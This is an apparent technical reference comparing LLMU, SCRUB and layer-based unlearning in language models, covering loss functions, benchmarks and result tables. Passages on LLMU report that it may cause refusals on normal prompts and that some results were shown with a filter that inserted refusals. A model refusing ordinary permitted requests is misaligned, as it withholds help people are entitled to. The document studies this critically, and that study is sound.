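# LLMU and distillation-based unlearning in language models: how they differ and what each fails at

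## What it means to remove data from a language model, and how removal is tested

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen training data, or no longer has a chosen ability, without retraining it from scratch. Demand for unlearning in language models has several sources. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people request deletion of their data, authors have sued over copyrighted text, and some developers want models that cannot help anyone build a weapon. The clean solution is to delete the text and train a new model on what remains, but that costs too much to repeat for every request. Researchers therefore look for ways to adjust the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the finished model.

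This reference compares two families of methods that act on the probabilities a model gives to the next token. The first trains the model to make unwanted answers less likely. Its best-known member is LLMU, the name later papers give to the method that Yao, Xu and Liu proposed in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023). The second uses distillation, which trains the model to copy a chosen set of predictions.

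### Next-token probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

As a running example, suppose the training data contained a private address, "She lives at 12 Elm Street", and the vocabulary held only four tokens: Elm, Oak, Mill and Park. After "She lives at 12", the model gives them logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1, which softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Unlearning should make the memorised token, Elm, less likely.

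Training a language model lowers its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Elm" and the model gives it a probability of 0.83, the loss is −ln 0.83, or about 0.19. A model without information about the street that gave each token a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of about 1.39.

Cross-entropy on a single correct token ignores how the model spreads the rest of its probability. To compare two whole distributions, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

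KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. It is also asymmetric. If P is the distribution from a model with no information about the street and Q is the distribution from the model that memorised it, KL(P‖Q) is about 1.05 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.79.

The order matters in distillation, where a student model learns to match the output probabilities of a teacher model. Forward KL puts the teacher first and reverse KL puts the student first. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that forward KL makes the student cover all the outputs the teacher treats as possible, which can spread its probability too widely, while reverse KL lets it settle on one likely output and ignore the others. Which works better is still an open question. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler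 Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), forward KL is the standard objective, but recent work on language models often reports better results with reverse KL. However, when *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) distilled a model of 1.82 billion parameters into one of 546 million, forward KL gave the student a lower cross-entropy than reverse KL (2.42 against 2.70) and took less computation.

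Forward KL equals the cross-entropy between teacher and student minus the teacher's entropy, which stays fixed while the student learns. Minimising forward KL is therefore ordinary training, except that the target is the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of the one correct token.

### Pushing away and copying

An unlearning method starts from the original model and a forget set, the examples whose influence it should remove. Most methods also use a retain set, examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Yao and colleagues call theirs "normal data".

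Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent on the forget set moves the weights in the opposite direction, which raises the loss on that data. Yao and colleagues write the update as θ ← θ + λ∇ℓ, where θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the loss and λ for the step size.

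In the example, if the method could adjust the four logits directly, one step of size 1 would lower Elm's logit by 0.17 and raise the other three by 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. The drop equals one minus Elm's current probability, so it gets larger as Elm gets less likely. The loss also has no upper limit, and the formula has no term that stops the process once Elm is unlikely enough or that preserves the rest of the model. LLMU adds two further losses to gradient ascent partly for this reason.

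Distillation does supply a stopping point. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes the original use, in which a small student learns from the softmax outputs of a large teacher. In unlearning the student often starts as a copy of the original model, and the teacher supplies the probabilities the student should end up with. Under forward KL, the push on each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the teacher gives Elm 0.25, the push starts at 0.58 and shrinks to zero as the student gets there. (Some teacher–student methods also drive the student away from its teacher on the forget set, and then the stopping point is gone again.)

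In distillation-based unlearning, the difficulty is getting a suitable teacher. The best teacher would be a model trained without the unwanted data, but anyone who had that model would not need to unlearn. Much of the difference between distillation methods is in what they use instead. In self-distillation, for instance, the teacher's predictions come from the same model that is being trained.

### Two different goals

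Papers use the word "unlearning" for two goals that call for different evidence.

One goal of unlearning is to match a model that never had certain records in its training data. This seems to be the goal of privacy and copyright requests. The standard of success is the oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data (the forget set). Some papers call it the retrained model or the retain model. The oracle may do quite well on the forget set, so a model that unlearns successfully may too.

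In *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, Chen and Yang (2023) trained a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, then asked it to unlearn 0.5% of the reviews. The original model labelled all of those reviews correctly. A model retrained without them still got 92.5% right, presumably because a model that can judge reviews can also judge ones it has not seen. Chen and Yang's own method scored 65.7%. They count lower as better, but 65.7% is an overshoot because the model now does worse on the deleted reviews than the model retrained without them.

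Overshooting can itself leak information. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, point out that an outsider can often tell whether a text was in the training data from the model's loss on it, since training makes that loss unusually low. Unlearning should raise the loss to the level of text the model never trained on. The text stands out if its loss stays below that level or rises far above it. In the four-token example, a loss of 1.39 on Elm would not stand out, but pushing Elm's probability down to 0.0001 gives an abnormally high loss of 9.2.

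The other goal is to prevent misuse by removing an ability so that nobody can easily restore it. For this goal, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses a forget set of examples that show the ability, such as Korean text or multiplication problems, which need not be part of the training data. An oracle is still the gold standard, but a method passes only if the ability stays low after an attacker has tried to bring it back. Meeting the first goal does not guarantee the second. In the paper's experiments, a model whose outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly still relearned the removed ability much faster than the oracle learned it.

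LLMU doesn't fit neatly under either goal. Yao and colleagues say they are not trying to match a retrained model. They want outputs on unwanted prompts to differ as much as possible from the unwanted answers, and they accept nonsense as a result, arguing that a harmful answer does more damage than a useless one. Tests built around an oracle therefore judge LLMU by a standard that Yao and colleagues did not adopt. This matters when interpreting its scores, although someone with a legal duty to delete data may reasonably not care what the method was designed to do.

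### The benchmarks

Four benchmarks come up again and again:

- TOFU, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), measures whether a model fine-tuned on facts about 200 invented authors can lose some of those authors and keep the rest.
- MUSE measures six properties of a model after it unlearns news articles or the Harry Potter books: verbatim recall, factual recall, privacy leakage, utility, and how well the method copes with large requests and with repeated ones.
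- WMDP, by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with 3,668 multiple-choice questions.
- MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), measures general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

TOFU and MUSE mostly test whether a model matches an oracle, WMDP tests whether an ability has been removed, and MMLU checks for damage. With all four, researchers run three kinds of tests, which cover behaviour on the forget set, utility, and relearning.

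### Behaviour on the forget set

The obvious test is to ask the model about the removed material. A common score is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording reappears, in order, in the model's answer. When Maini and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B with questions about authors they had invented, it scored 0.36 before it was trained on any material about them and 0.98 after fine-tuning. An unlearned model that scores close to zero therefore behaves differently from a model that was never trained on them, so zero is the wrong target.

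TOFU's main score, forget quality, deals with this by comparing the unlearned model with an oracle. For each question, TOFU computes a truth ratio, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a reworded correct answer, adjusted for length. The correct answer is reworded because a model can stop producing the exact sentence it trained on and still assign a higher probability to the right fact. TOFU then compares the two models' truth ratios over the whole forget set using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. Forget quality is the resulting p-value, and a tiny value means the two models are easy to tell apart. It was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for a Llama-2-7B model that had not unlearned anything, compared with an oracle on the 10% forget set.

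*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) counts any p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This reading is common but needs some care, because a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. TOFU's smallest task removes two authors with 20 questions each, so the test has only 40 questions in which to find a difference.

WMDP needs no oracle. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Li and colleagues want unlearning to lower accuracy on WMDP while accuracy on MMLU holds steady. They argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to put the facts together.

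### Utility

Utility is how well the model still performs on everything outside the forget set. A model badly damaged by gradient ascent could pass nearly any test of forgetting, so forgetting scores mean little without a utility score. In the worst case, known as collapse, the model can no longer produce coherent text.

TOFU measures utility on three sets of data, each further from the removed material: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general world facts. It takes three scores on each set and combines all nine with a harmonic mean, which a single low score can pull down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.31. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still reports TOFU's two scores, forget quality and model utility, alongside ROUGE-L.

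Maini and colleagues tried four simple methods and found the trade-off in every case. On the 1% task, utility held up reasonably well, but none of the methods reached a forget quality of 0.05. On the larger tasks some did, but the models became unusable. One model's answer to a question about an author's career trailed off into "running running running". When the researchers combined gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, answers about the remaining invented authors got much worse, answers about real authors suffered less, and answers about world facts barely changed, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed most of the damage.

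MMLU has a related weakness. The usual scoring method takes the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's answer, so the score gives no direct evidence that the model can still write a sensible paragraph.

### Relearning

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model, usually on part or all of the forget set, and measures how fast the removed material returns. Because any model can learn new material, the result is compared with how fast the oracle learns the same material. If the unlearned model learns it much faster, the knowledge was probably still in the weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues repeat the test at several learning rates and report the strongest recovery. Another version fine-tunes on one part of the removed material and tests on a different part, so that any recovery cannot come from the fine-tuning examples.

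Researchers disagree about how much weight to give relearning as a test. Lee, Foote and colleagues treat it as the main criterion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared it with three other attacks: crafting prompts, extracting knowledge from the model's internal states, and adding noise to the text. They checked whether scores taken before each attack still predicted scores after it. Relearning disrupted the scores most, and ROUGE-L was the least reliable score under it. Extraction strength was the most reliable score. It depends on how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. Yet Wang and colleagues consider crafted prompts and internal readouts more important than relearning as tests of robustness. The right priority probably depends on access, because relearning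 requires fine-tuning, which is possible for anyone who downloads the weights but not for someone who can only type prompts.

### Two meanings of "layered"

The word "layered" has two established uses in this literature. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a staged procedure that splits the forget set into parts and unlearns a growing share of them to resist relearning. Chen and Yang use "unlearning layers" for small trainable modules that they insert into a model whose own weights stay frozen. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also uses the term "unlearning layers", but for existing layers of the network that the method selects for updating. LLMU is not layered in any of these senses. Its loss has three parts, which it applies together.

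## LLMU: gradient ascent with a random-answer loss and a retention loss

LLMU is meant for developers who have examples of what a model should not write but no better answers to replace them. Users and testers can supply such examples cheaply. Each example pairs a prompt with an unwanted answer. The pairs need not come from the model's training data, because they can represent a general fault such as harmfulness. Gradient ascent suits this situation because it needs only the unwanted answer. Yao and colleagues argue that a language model has enough capacity to tolerate gradient ascent, despite the method's reputation for being coarse, but their own early experiments suggest that this tolerance is limited.

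### The three losses

At each training step LLMU changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_fgt − ε₂∇L_rdn − ε₃∇L_nor

Each ∇L is the gradient of one loss, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the weight of each loss. The minus signs mean the update lowers all three losses.

The forget loss, L_fgt, is the gradient ascent part. For a prompt x and an unwanted answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

L_fgt = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

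added up over the forget set. This is cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the unwanted answer less likely. The sum covers only the answer's tokens. Yao and colleagues found this much more effective than including the prompt's tokens too.

The random mismatch loss, L_rdn, trains the model to respond to each forget prompt with unrelated answers from the normal data. For example, a question about stealing a dog might be paired with an answer about the Gregorian calendar. The loss is the average cross-entropy of the unrelated answers, and ordinary gradient descent minimizes it. A model can stop giving a harmful answer either by forgetting that answer or by losing the ability to write coherent text. Training on grammatical sentences, even irrelevant ones, should make the second outcome less likely.

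Yao and colleagues compare this loss to label smoothing, a technique for classifiers that moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to the others. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) develops the idea further, but reports that the best amount of smoothing depends on the model and both datasets, and changes during training.

The retention loss, L_nor, is the forward KL divergence between the original model and the current one on normal data:

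L_nor = Σᵢ KL(p_original(· | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ‖ p_current(· | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

The retention loss is a form of distillation in which the original model is the teacher on prompts where nothing should change. LLMU and the distillation methods treat the retain set in much the same way and differ mainly on the forget set. Yao and colleagues also tried ordinary cross-entropy on the normal data, but it did not preserve performance well. They chose forward KL over reverse KL for its wider coverage. The KL loss requires keeping a second, frozen copy of the model in memory during training. Gradient ascent with a KL penalty has since become a common baseline, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

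ByteDance's *LLM Unlearning* (2023), the released code for the harmfulness experiment, sets the three weights to 0.5, 1 and 1 by default. It trains for 1,000 steps on batches of two examples, with five random answers per forget prompt. The learning rate starts at 2 × 10⁻⁶ and falls linearly to zero.

The code also departs from the formulas in places. In the mismatch loss, the script appears to get the answer's starting position wrong because it uses the length of a two-item container instead of the length of the tokenised question. The loss then covers nearly all of the harmful question as well as the random answer. The script also has an emergency stop meant to end training once the forget loss passes 100, but it compares that limit with the negated loss, which is never above zero. The stop therefore cannot trigger, and only the step limit ends a run.

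Later papers that cite LLMU do not always include all three of its losses. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) leaves out random mismatch, saying it suits question-and-answer data better. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* credits Yao and colleagues with plain gradient ascent and lists mismatch as a separate method. An LLMU score reported in another paper may therefore come from a version with fewer losses.

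### Why gradient ascent collapses

In the four-token example, the push on Elm's logit is 1 minus Elm's current probability, so it starts at 0.17 and grows towards 1. The table shows the example over repeated steps of size 1, with ascent applied directly to the four logits.

| Steps taken | Probability of Elm | Next push on Elm's logit | Loss on Elm | Probability of Oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
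| 5 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 5.4 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 9.3 | 0.996 |
| 36 | 2 × 10⁻²⁷ | 1 | 61 | 1 |

On the sixth step, ascent passes 0.25, the level of a model with no information about the street, and the gradient is still growing. From about the tenth step, each step adds 2 to the loss, 1 from lowering Elm's logit and 1 from raising Oak's. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) identifies the same two routes to a higher loss and points out that neither has an upper limit.

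*Negative Preference Optimization* derives the constant push of gradient ascent for a simple classifier and concludes that the model's distance from its starting point can grow linearly with the number of training steps. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that, in simple multi-layer networks, the logits grow large as the loss approaches its maximum, and the weights and gradients can then diverge.

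In a real network, the weights that produce "Elm" also help produce everything else. Each step that lowers the probability of "Elm" after this prompt also shifts the model's output on other prompts, and the steps stay large long after the model has stopped producing "Elm". When *Negative Preference Optimization* tested ascent alone, forget quality improved briefly and then dropped, utility fell to zero, and the model wrote gibberish. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on the retain set exploded within tens of steps. That paper left plain ascent out of its comparison of 14 methods, calling it a degenerate case rather than a method.

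Yao and colleagues have nearly the opposite concern, that ascent achieves very little when the gradient is small. Each step raises the loss by about λ‖∇ℓ‖², the step size times the squared length of the gradient. Both concerns are right, but they apply at different stages. The gradient is small at the start, when the model is almost certain of the memorised token.

Suppose the vocabulary held only Elm and Oak, and the model gave Elm a probability of 0.999. Gradient ascent with steps of size 1 would need about 500 steps to bring that down to 0.5, but only five more to push it below 0.001. Ascent is weakest on the text the model knows best and gets stronger as the model forgets it, which makes it hard to know when to stop.

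Random mismatch helps with the slow start. The appendix argues that it works when the random answer's gradient points the opposite way from the unwanted answer's, and Yao and colleagues hope that random sampling will sometimes produce such an answer. In the four-token example it always helps. Training the model to answer "Park" lowers Elm's logit by Elm's current probability, 0.83, at the moment when ascent lowers it by only 0.17. With the default weights of 0.5 and 1, the combined push starts at 0.92 and shrinks to 0.5 as Elm disappears. (This neat sum holds only for the first token of an answer. After that, the preceding words differ between the two losses.)

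So the combined push shrinks but never reaches zero. The retention loss can counter it only indirectly, where pushing Elm any lower would also disturb the normal answers. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* concludes that ascent with a retain loss settles, though right beside the margin cliff. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the forget loss, having no lower bound, does not reward keeping anything from the original model, and that gibberish appears even with a retain loss that rewards legible text.

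### Early failures on OPT-1.3B

Yao and colleagues developed LLMU's additions to gradient ascent after failed experiments. They first applied ascent directly to OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The forget set was harmful question-and-answer pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, and the normal data came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions.

After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, yet the model still gave harmful answers. It stopped giving them only after about 1,000 batches, when it output only blank space.

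The table above suggests one reason why harmful answers persisted despite such a high loss. By the time the loss on Elm passes 60, Oak has practically all the probability. Yao and colleagues give the example of a question about hurting people, where the likely next tokens are "Gun", "Poison" and "Fire". Lowering the probability of "Gun" raises that of the other tokens, and most of the increase may go to "Poison". A high forget loss shows that the model will not repeat one particular wording, but gives little information about what it will write instead. To remedy this, they continued unlearning for three to five times as many batches after the loss became abnormally high, and added the mismatch loss.

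After about 1,000 batches of unlearning, the model also answered normal prompts with nonsense. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it repeatedly output the label that marks the start of an answer. Yao and colleagues concluded that preserving normal behaviour is generally harder than forgetting, which is why LLMU has a retention loss.

### The format shortcut

Training can also go wrong when the normal data and the forget set have different formats. If the forget set consists of questions and answers while the normal data is text from novels, the model can satisfy all three losses by producing junk whenever the prompt looks like a question. It would seem to have unlearned harmfulness and kept its ability to continue a novel, but it would fail on ordinary questions from users. Yao and colleagues therefore match the formats. They pair PKU-SafeRLHF with TruthfulQA, which also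 consists of questions, and a Harry Potter novel with BookCorpus, a collection of book text.

Matching formats removes only the most obvious cue for recognising the target data. *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning* finds that gradient-ascent methods work by recognising this data and suppressing related output.

Some of the sample outputs in Yao and colleagues' paper fit this finding. The "harmful" test prompts include a few harmless ones, such as how to decrease the risk from lightning. Llama 2 answered that question with a string of repeated characters after one version of LLMU and with blank space after the other. But after both versions, it gave ordinary answers to a TruthfulQA question about which common vaccines permanently modify DNA. A few samples prove little, but the model may have learned to tell two datasets apart at least as much as to recognise harm.

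### Results in three applications

Yao and colleagues tested LLMU on OPT-1.3B, OPT-2.7B, and Llama 2 7B. They report results for two versions, one without the random mismatch loss ("GA") and one with it ("GA+Mismatch").

In the harmfulness experiment, an automated moderation model judged answers to 200 prompts. In the copyright experiment, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to make sure it had trained on the book. After unlearning, they gave each model 200-character passages and compared its continuations with the next 200 characters of the novel. The third experiment used wrong answers from HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). An answer counted as a hallucination if its similarity to the wrong answer was 10% higher than its similarity to the right one.

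The table shows the results on the prompts used for unlearning. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output.

| Measure | Model | Original | GA | GA+Mismatch | Diversity, original | Diversity, GA | Diversity, GA+Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | OPT-1.3B | 47% | 1% | 6% | 0.787 | 0.118 | 0.832 |
| Harmful answers | OPT-2.7B | 52.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 0.823 | 0.206 | 0.275 |
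| Harmful answers | Llama 2 7B | 54% | 2% | 1% | 0.355 | 0.953 | 0.240 |
| Harry Potter leakage | OPT-1.3B | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Harry Potter leakage | OPT-2.7B | 74% | 0% | 0% | 0.819 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Harry Potter leakage | Llama 2 7B | 81% | 0% | 1% | 0.667 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Hallucination | OPT-1.3B | 58.5% | 11% | 15% | 0.852 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Hallucination | OPT-2.7B | 60% | 10.5% | 12.5% | 0.846 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
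| Hallucination | Llama 2 7B | 49.5% | 13% | 11.5% | 0.435 | 0.035 | 0.009 |

LLMU stops the unwanted answers. The effect also carries over to similar prompts that the models had not seen during unlearning, where harmful answers fell to between 1% and 7%. But ordinary fine-tuning on BookCorpus left Llama 2 with 51% harmful answers.

The diversity scores show how LLMU achieved this. A score of 0.007 means roughly one distinct token in every 140. On Harry Potter passages, OPT-1.3B wrote "Harry" repeatedly after the GA version, and Llama 2 mostly wrote blank space. This fits the method's aims, since Yao and colleagues accept nonsense on forget prompts. But the leak rate cannot distinguish a model that has forgotten the novel from one that can no longer write coherently when prompted with such a passage.

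The leak rate is also a loose measure of memorisation. A continuation counts as a leak if its overlap with the real text exceeds a threshold, which Yao and colleagues set at 10% of the average overlap score they computed on sentences from the novel. Fine-tuning OPT-1.3B on BookCorpus, which is not Harry Potter text, raised its leak rate from 15% to 78%. They attribute this to the model starting to write longer, invented passages about Harry Potter. The 81% leak rate for the original Llama 2 therefore does not necessarily mean it could recite the book.

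The hallucination measure is just as easy to satisfy, because blank space resembles neither the right answer nor the wrong one and so counts as a success. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the model only has to learn which questions to answer and which to leave unanswered. They expected this to be possible because HaluEval's questions are deliberately misleading while TruthfulQA's are straightforward. That is an odd description of TruthfulQA, which includes misleading questions such as which vaccines modify DNA.

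A high diversity score doesn't guarantee readable text either. The GA version of Llama 2 scored 0.953 on harmful prompts, the highest value in the table, but its printed samples consist largely of the fragment "texttt" repeated without spaces. The scoring method may have counted an unbroken string as a single token. OPT-1.3B with random mismatch scored 0.832, but most of its printed samples are blank.

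In the version published at NeurIPS 2024, Yao and colleagues ran the printed samples through a nonsense detector and replaced whatever it caught with "I can't assist it." Those refusals came from the filter, not the unlearned models, so readers who know only this version may get a better impression of the models' outputs.

### Whether LLMU preserved utility

Yao and colleagues measured utility by scoring responses to normal prompts with a reward model, a network that rates the quality of answers, and by measuring how similar the responses were to the original model's. In the harmfulness experiment on OPT-1.3B, the average reward was −3.60 before unlearning, −3.84 after GA and −2.98 after GA+Mismatch. They conclude that utility stayed at a similar level, but there are several reasons to doubt that the scores support this.

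Reward can stay nearly the same after unlearning even when the new answers have much less in common with the old ones. When Llama 2 unlearned harmfulness with random mismatch, its reward went from −3.34 to −3.44, while its similarity score fell from −0.42 to −1.32.

Some rewards also rose for no obvious reason. Llama 2's rose from −3.47 to −2.10 after it unlearned hallucinations. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise on OPT-1.3B to random sampling, but noise large enough to cause that rise could also hide real damage. The smaller models also had little ability to lose. OPT-1.3B, for example, answered before any unlearning that Pocahontas married her father.

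Another weakness is that the normal test prompts in the harmfulness and hallucination experiments came from TruthfulQA, which also supplied the normal training data. Yao and colleagues do not say whether they held out the test questions. ByteDance's script suggests that they did, at least for harmfulness, because it uses 70% of TruthfulQA for the retention loss and reserves 20% for testing. But it draws the random answers for the mismatch loss from the whole file, including answers to the reserved questions and answers that TruthfulQA marks as incorrect.

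Even with a clean split, this would test LLMU only on the kind of question whose answers it was trained to preserve. The experiments include no broad test of knowledge such as MMLU, so they don't show how unlearning affected the models' other abilities.

Yao and colleagues also claimed at first that random mismatch helps to preserve utility. In most cases, comparing the GA and GA+Mismatch results doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch term, because the two versions also differ in other settings. Both include the retention loss, despite GA's name. On OPT-1.3B, GA used a learning rate ten times higher than GA+Mismatch in all three applications. In the harmfulness experiment on Llama 2, the weight on the forget loss was 0.05 for GA and 2 for GA+Mismatch.

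Only two pairs of runs, both on Llama 2, have matching settings, and their results conflict. Random mismatch lowered the reward in the Harry Potter experiment, from −4.66 to −4.83, and raised it in the hallucination experiment, from −2.58 to −2.10. The similarity score rose in the first and fell in the second. Yao and colleagues dropped the claim from the NeurIPS version and added that LLMU may cause refusals on normal prompts.

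### The comparison with RLHF, and templated refusals

Developers usually discourage harmful answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Yao and colleagues ran the full RLHF procedure on OPT-1.3B with mostly default settings, and LLMU needed about 2% as much computing time on the same graphics processor.

| Method on OPT-1.3B | Harmful answers, unlearned prompts | Harmful answers, unseen prompts | Diversity, unlearned prompts | Reward on normal prompts |
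|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 53% | 0.787 | −3.60 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.868 | −3.21 |
| GA | 1% | 3% | 0.118 | −3.84 |
| GA+Mismatch | 6% | 7% | 0.832 | −2.98 |
| GA+Template | 1% | 3% | 0.864 | −3.26 |

GA produced fewer harmful answers than RLHF, which is the basis for the claim that unlearning can achieve better alignment with a fraction of the computation. The gap is small, though, at two harmful answers (1%) versus eight (4%) on 200 prompts. GA+Mismatch did slightly worse than RLHF on the unlearned prompts and about the same on unseen ones. RLHF also has the harder task of teaching the model what a good answer looks like. LLMU's lower computation is a real benefit for a developer who would accept blank output, and Yao and colleagues recommend it only to people with few resources whose priority is to stop bad answers.

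The last row of the table replaces the random answers with the fixed sentence "I can't assist it." This version matched GA's harmful rates, though Yao and colleagues re-tuned the three loss weights for it, so it is not a clean comparison. It is probably the most usable form of LLMU, since people who ask a harmful question get a refusal instead of an empty reply. Gradient ascent still runs alongside the template, so the forget loss remains unbounded. Yao and colleagues also suggest a simpler way to get the same result, which is to leave the training unchanged, check the unlearned model's output for nonsense, and replace any nonsense with the refusal.

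## SCRUB and unlearning layers: training a student to disagree with its teacher

LLMU's forget loss lowers the probability of one unwanted answer at a time. Two other methods from 2023 use all of the model's predictions instead. Both keep the original model as a frozen teacher and train a copy of it, the student, to match the teacher on the retain set and differ from it on the forget set. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) proposed SCRUB, the first of these methods, for image classifiers. Chen and Yang adapted the idea to language models and trained only small added layers.

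### SCRUB

SCRUB trains the student to minimise

L = (α/Nᵣ) Σ_retain KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student) + (γ/Nᵣ) Σ_retain ℓ − (1/N_f) Σ_forget KL(p_teacher ‖ p_student)

Here Nᵣ and N_f are the sizes of the retain set and the forget set, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss on the correct label, and α and γ are weights. The α term is distillation on the retain set. The last term has a minus sign, so lowering L increases the distance between student and teacher on the forget set.

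Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the last term alone. The student forgot the chosen images but also got worse on the rest, so they added the α term to prevent this. The γ term added a small, consistent protection but sometimes weakened forgetting.

Minimising the whole sum at once made the loss oscillate, because it moved the student toward the teacher on some images and away from it on others. SCRUB therefore alternates between one pass over the forget set, which moves the student away from the teacher, and one pass over the retain set, which repairs the damage. It repeats this for two to ten rounds, then makes extra retain passes to restore any lost accuracy. With too few forget passes, the student went back to labelling the forget set correctly, and without the extra retain passes, one run never reached a good balance between forgetting and accuracy.

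The experiments used standard image networks on small photographs (CIFAR) and celebrity faces (Lacuna). The table compares SCRUB with retraining and with NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. All figures are error rates in percent.

| Test | Original | Retrained | NegGrad+ | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget 25 CIFAR images: error on them | 0 | 28.8 | 41.3 | 40.8 |
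| Forget 25 Lacuna faces: error on them | 0 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 24.8 |
| Forget 100 mislabelled images: test error on the two confused classes | 56.0 | 24.0 | 47.5 | 19.0 |
| Forget a whole CIFAR-100 class: error on it | 0 | 100 | 49.5 | 100 |
| Same task: error on the test set | 35.8 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 38.3 |

SCRUB did much better than NegGrad+ at undoing mislabelled data and at removing a whole class. The two were about equal on the 25 CIFAR images. SCRUB overshot the retrained model on both small forget sets, by 12 and 20 percentage points.

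Kurmanji and colleagues consider high error on the deleted data appropriate for some purposes, such as removing a bias, but not for privacy. In one privacy test, an attacker tried to tell 100 deleted images from images the model had never seen. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The attacker scored 65% against the original model, 54% against a model retrained without the deleted images, and 78% against SCRUB, so unlearning with SCRUB had made the deleted images easier to identify.

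Their remedy is to "rewind". They save the student after every pass and, at the end, measure its error on unseen examples of the same kind as the forget set. They then go back to the saved version whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. This brought the attacker down to 59% without retraining a model. But rewinding can't help when SCRUB has forgotten too little, and it needs comparable unseen examples, which are easy to find for photographs of cats and probably much harder to find for one person's private records.

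Kurmanji and colleagues left language models to future work. Other researchers later adapted SCRUB to them, including for tests on hazardous knowledge.

### Chen and Yang's unlearning layers

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is a stack of blocks, each with a feed-forward network that transforms each token's representation. Chen and Yang place their unlearning layers after the feed-forward networks and train only these layers, which amount to 0.5% of the parameters.

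The training objective has three losses. The first is SCRUB's pair of KL terms, which pull the student's outputs toward the teacher's on the retain set and push them away on the forget set. The second is the task loss on the retain set, which is cross-entropy when the task is classification. The third uses gradient ascent to make the model worse at predicting masked words in the forget set's text. The researchers set the loss weights by grid search and, as in SCRUB, alternate between the two sets, starting with a pass over the retain set.

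They tested the method on T5-base and a larger, 3-billion-parameter version of T5, an older Google language model. The models had learned either to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, or to summarise conversations from the SAMSum dataset. Each simulated request was to remove all data connected with certain names, such as an actor's or a speaker's. The table gives the IMDB results.

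| Model and share removed | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, unlearning layers | Forget-set accuracy, retrained | Forget-set accuracy, unlearning layers | Seconds to retrain | Seconds to unlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base, 0.5% | 92.8% | 93.0% | 92.5% | 65.7% | 6,685 | 1,200 |
| T5-base, 10% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 90.2% | 57.2% | 6,026 | 1,828 |
| T5-3B, 0.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 94.8% | 70.2% | 26,855 | 9,240 |
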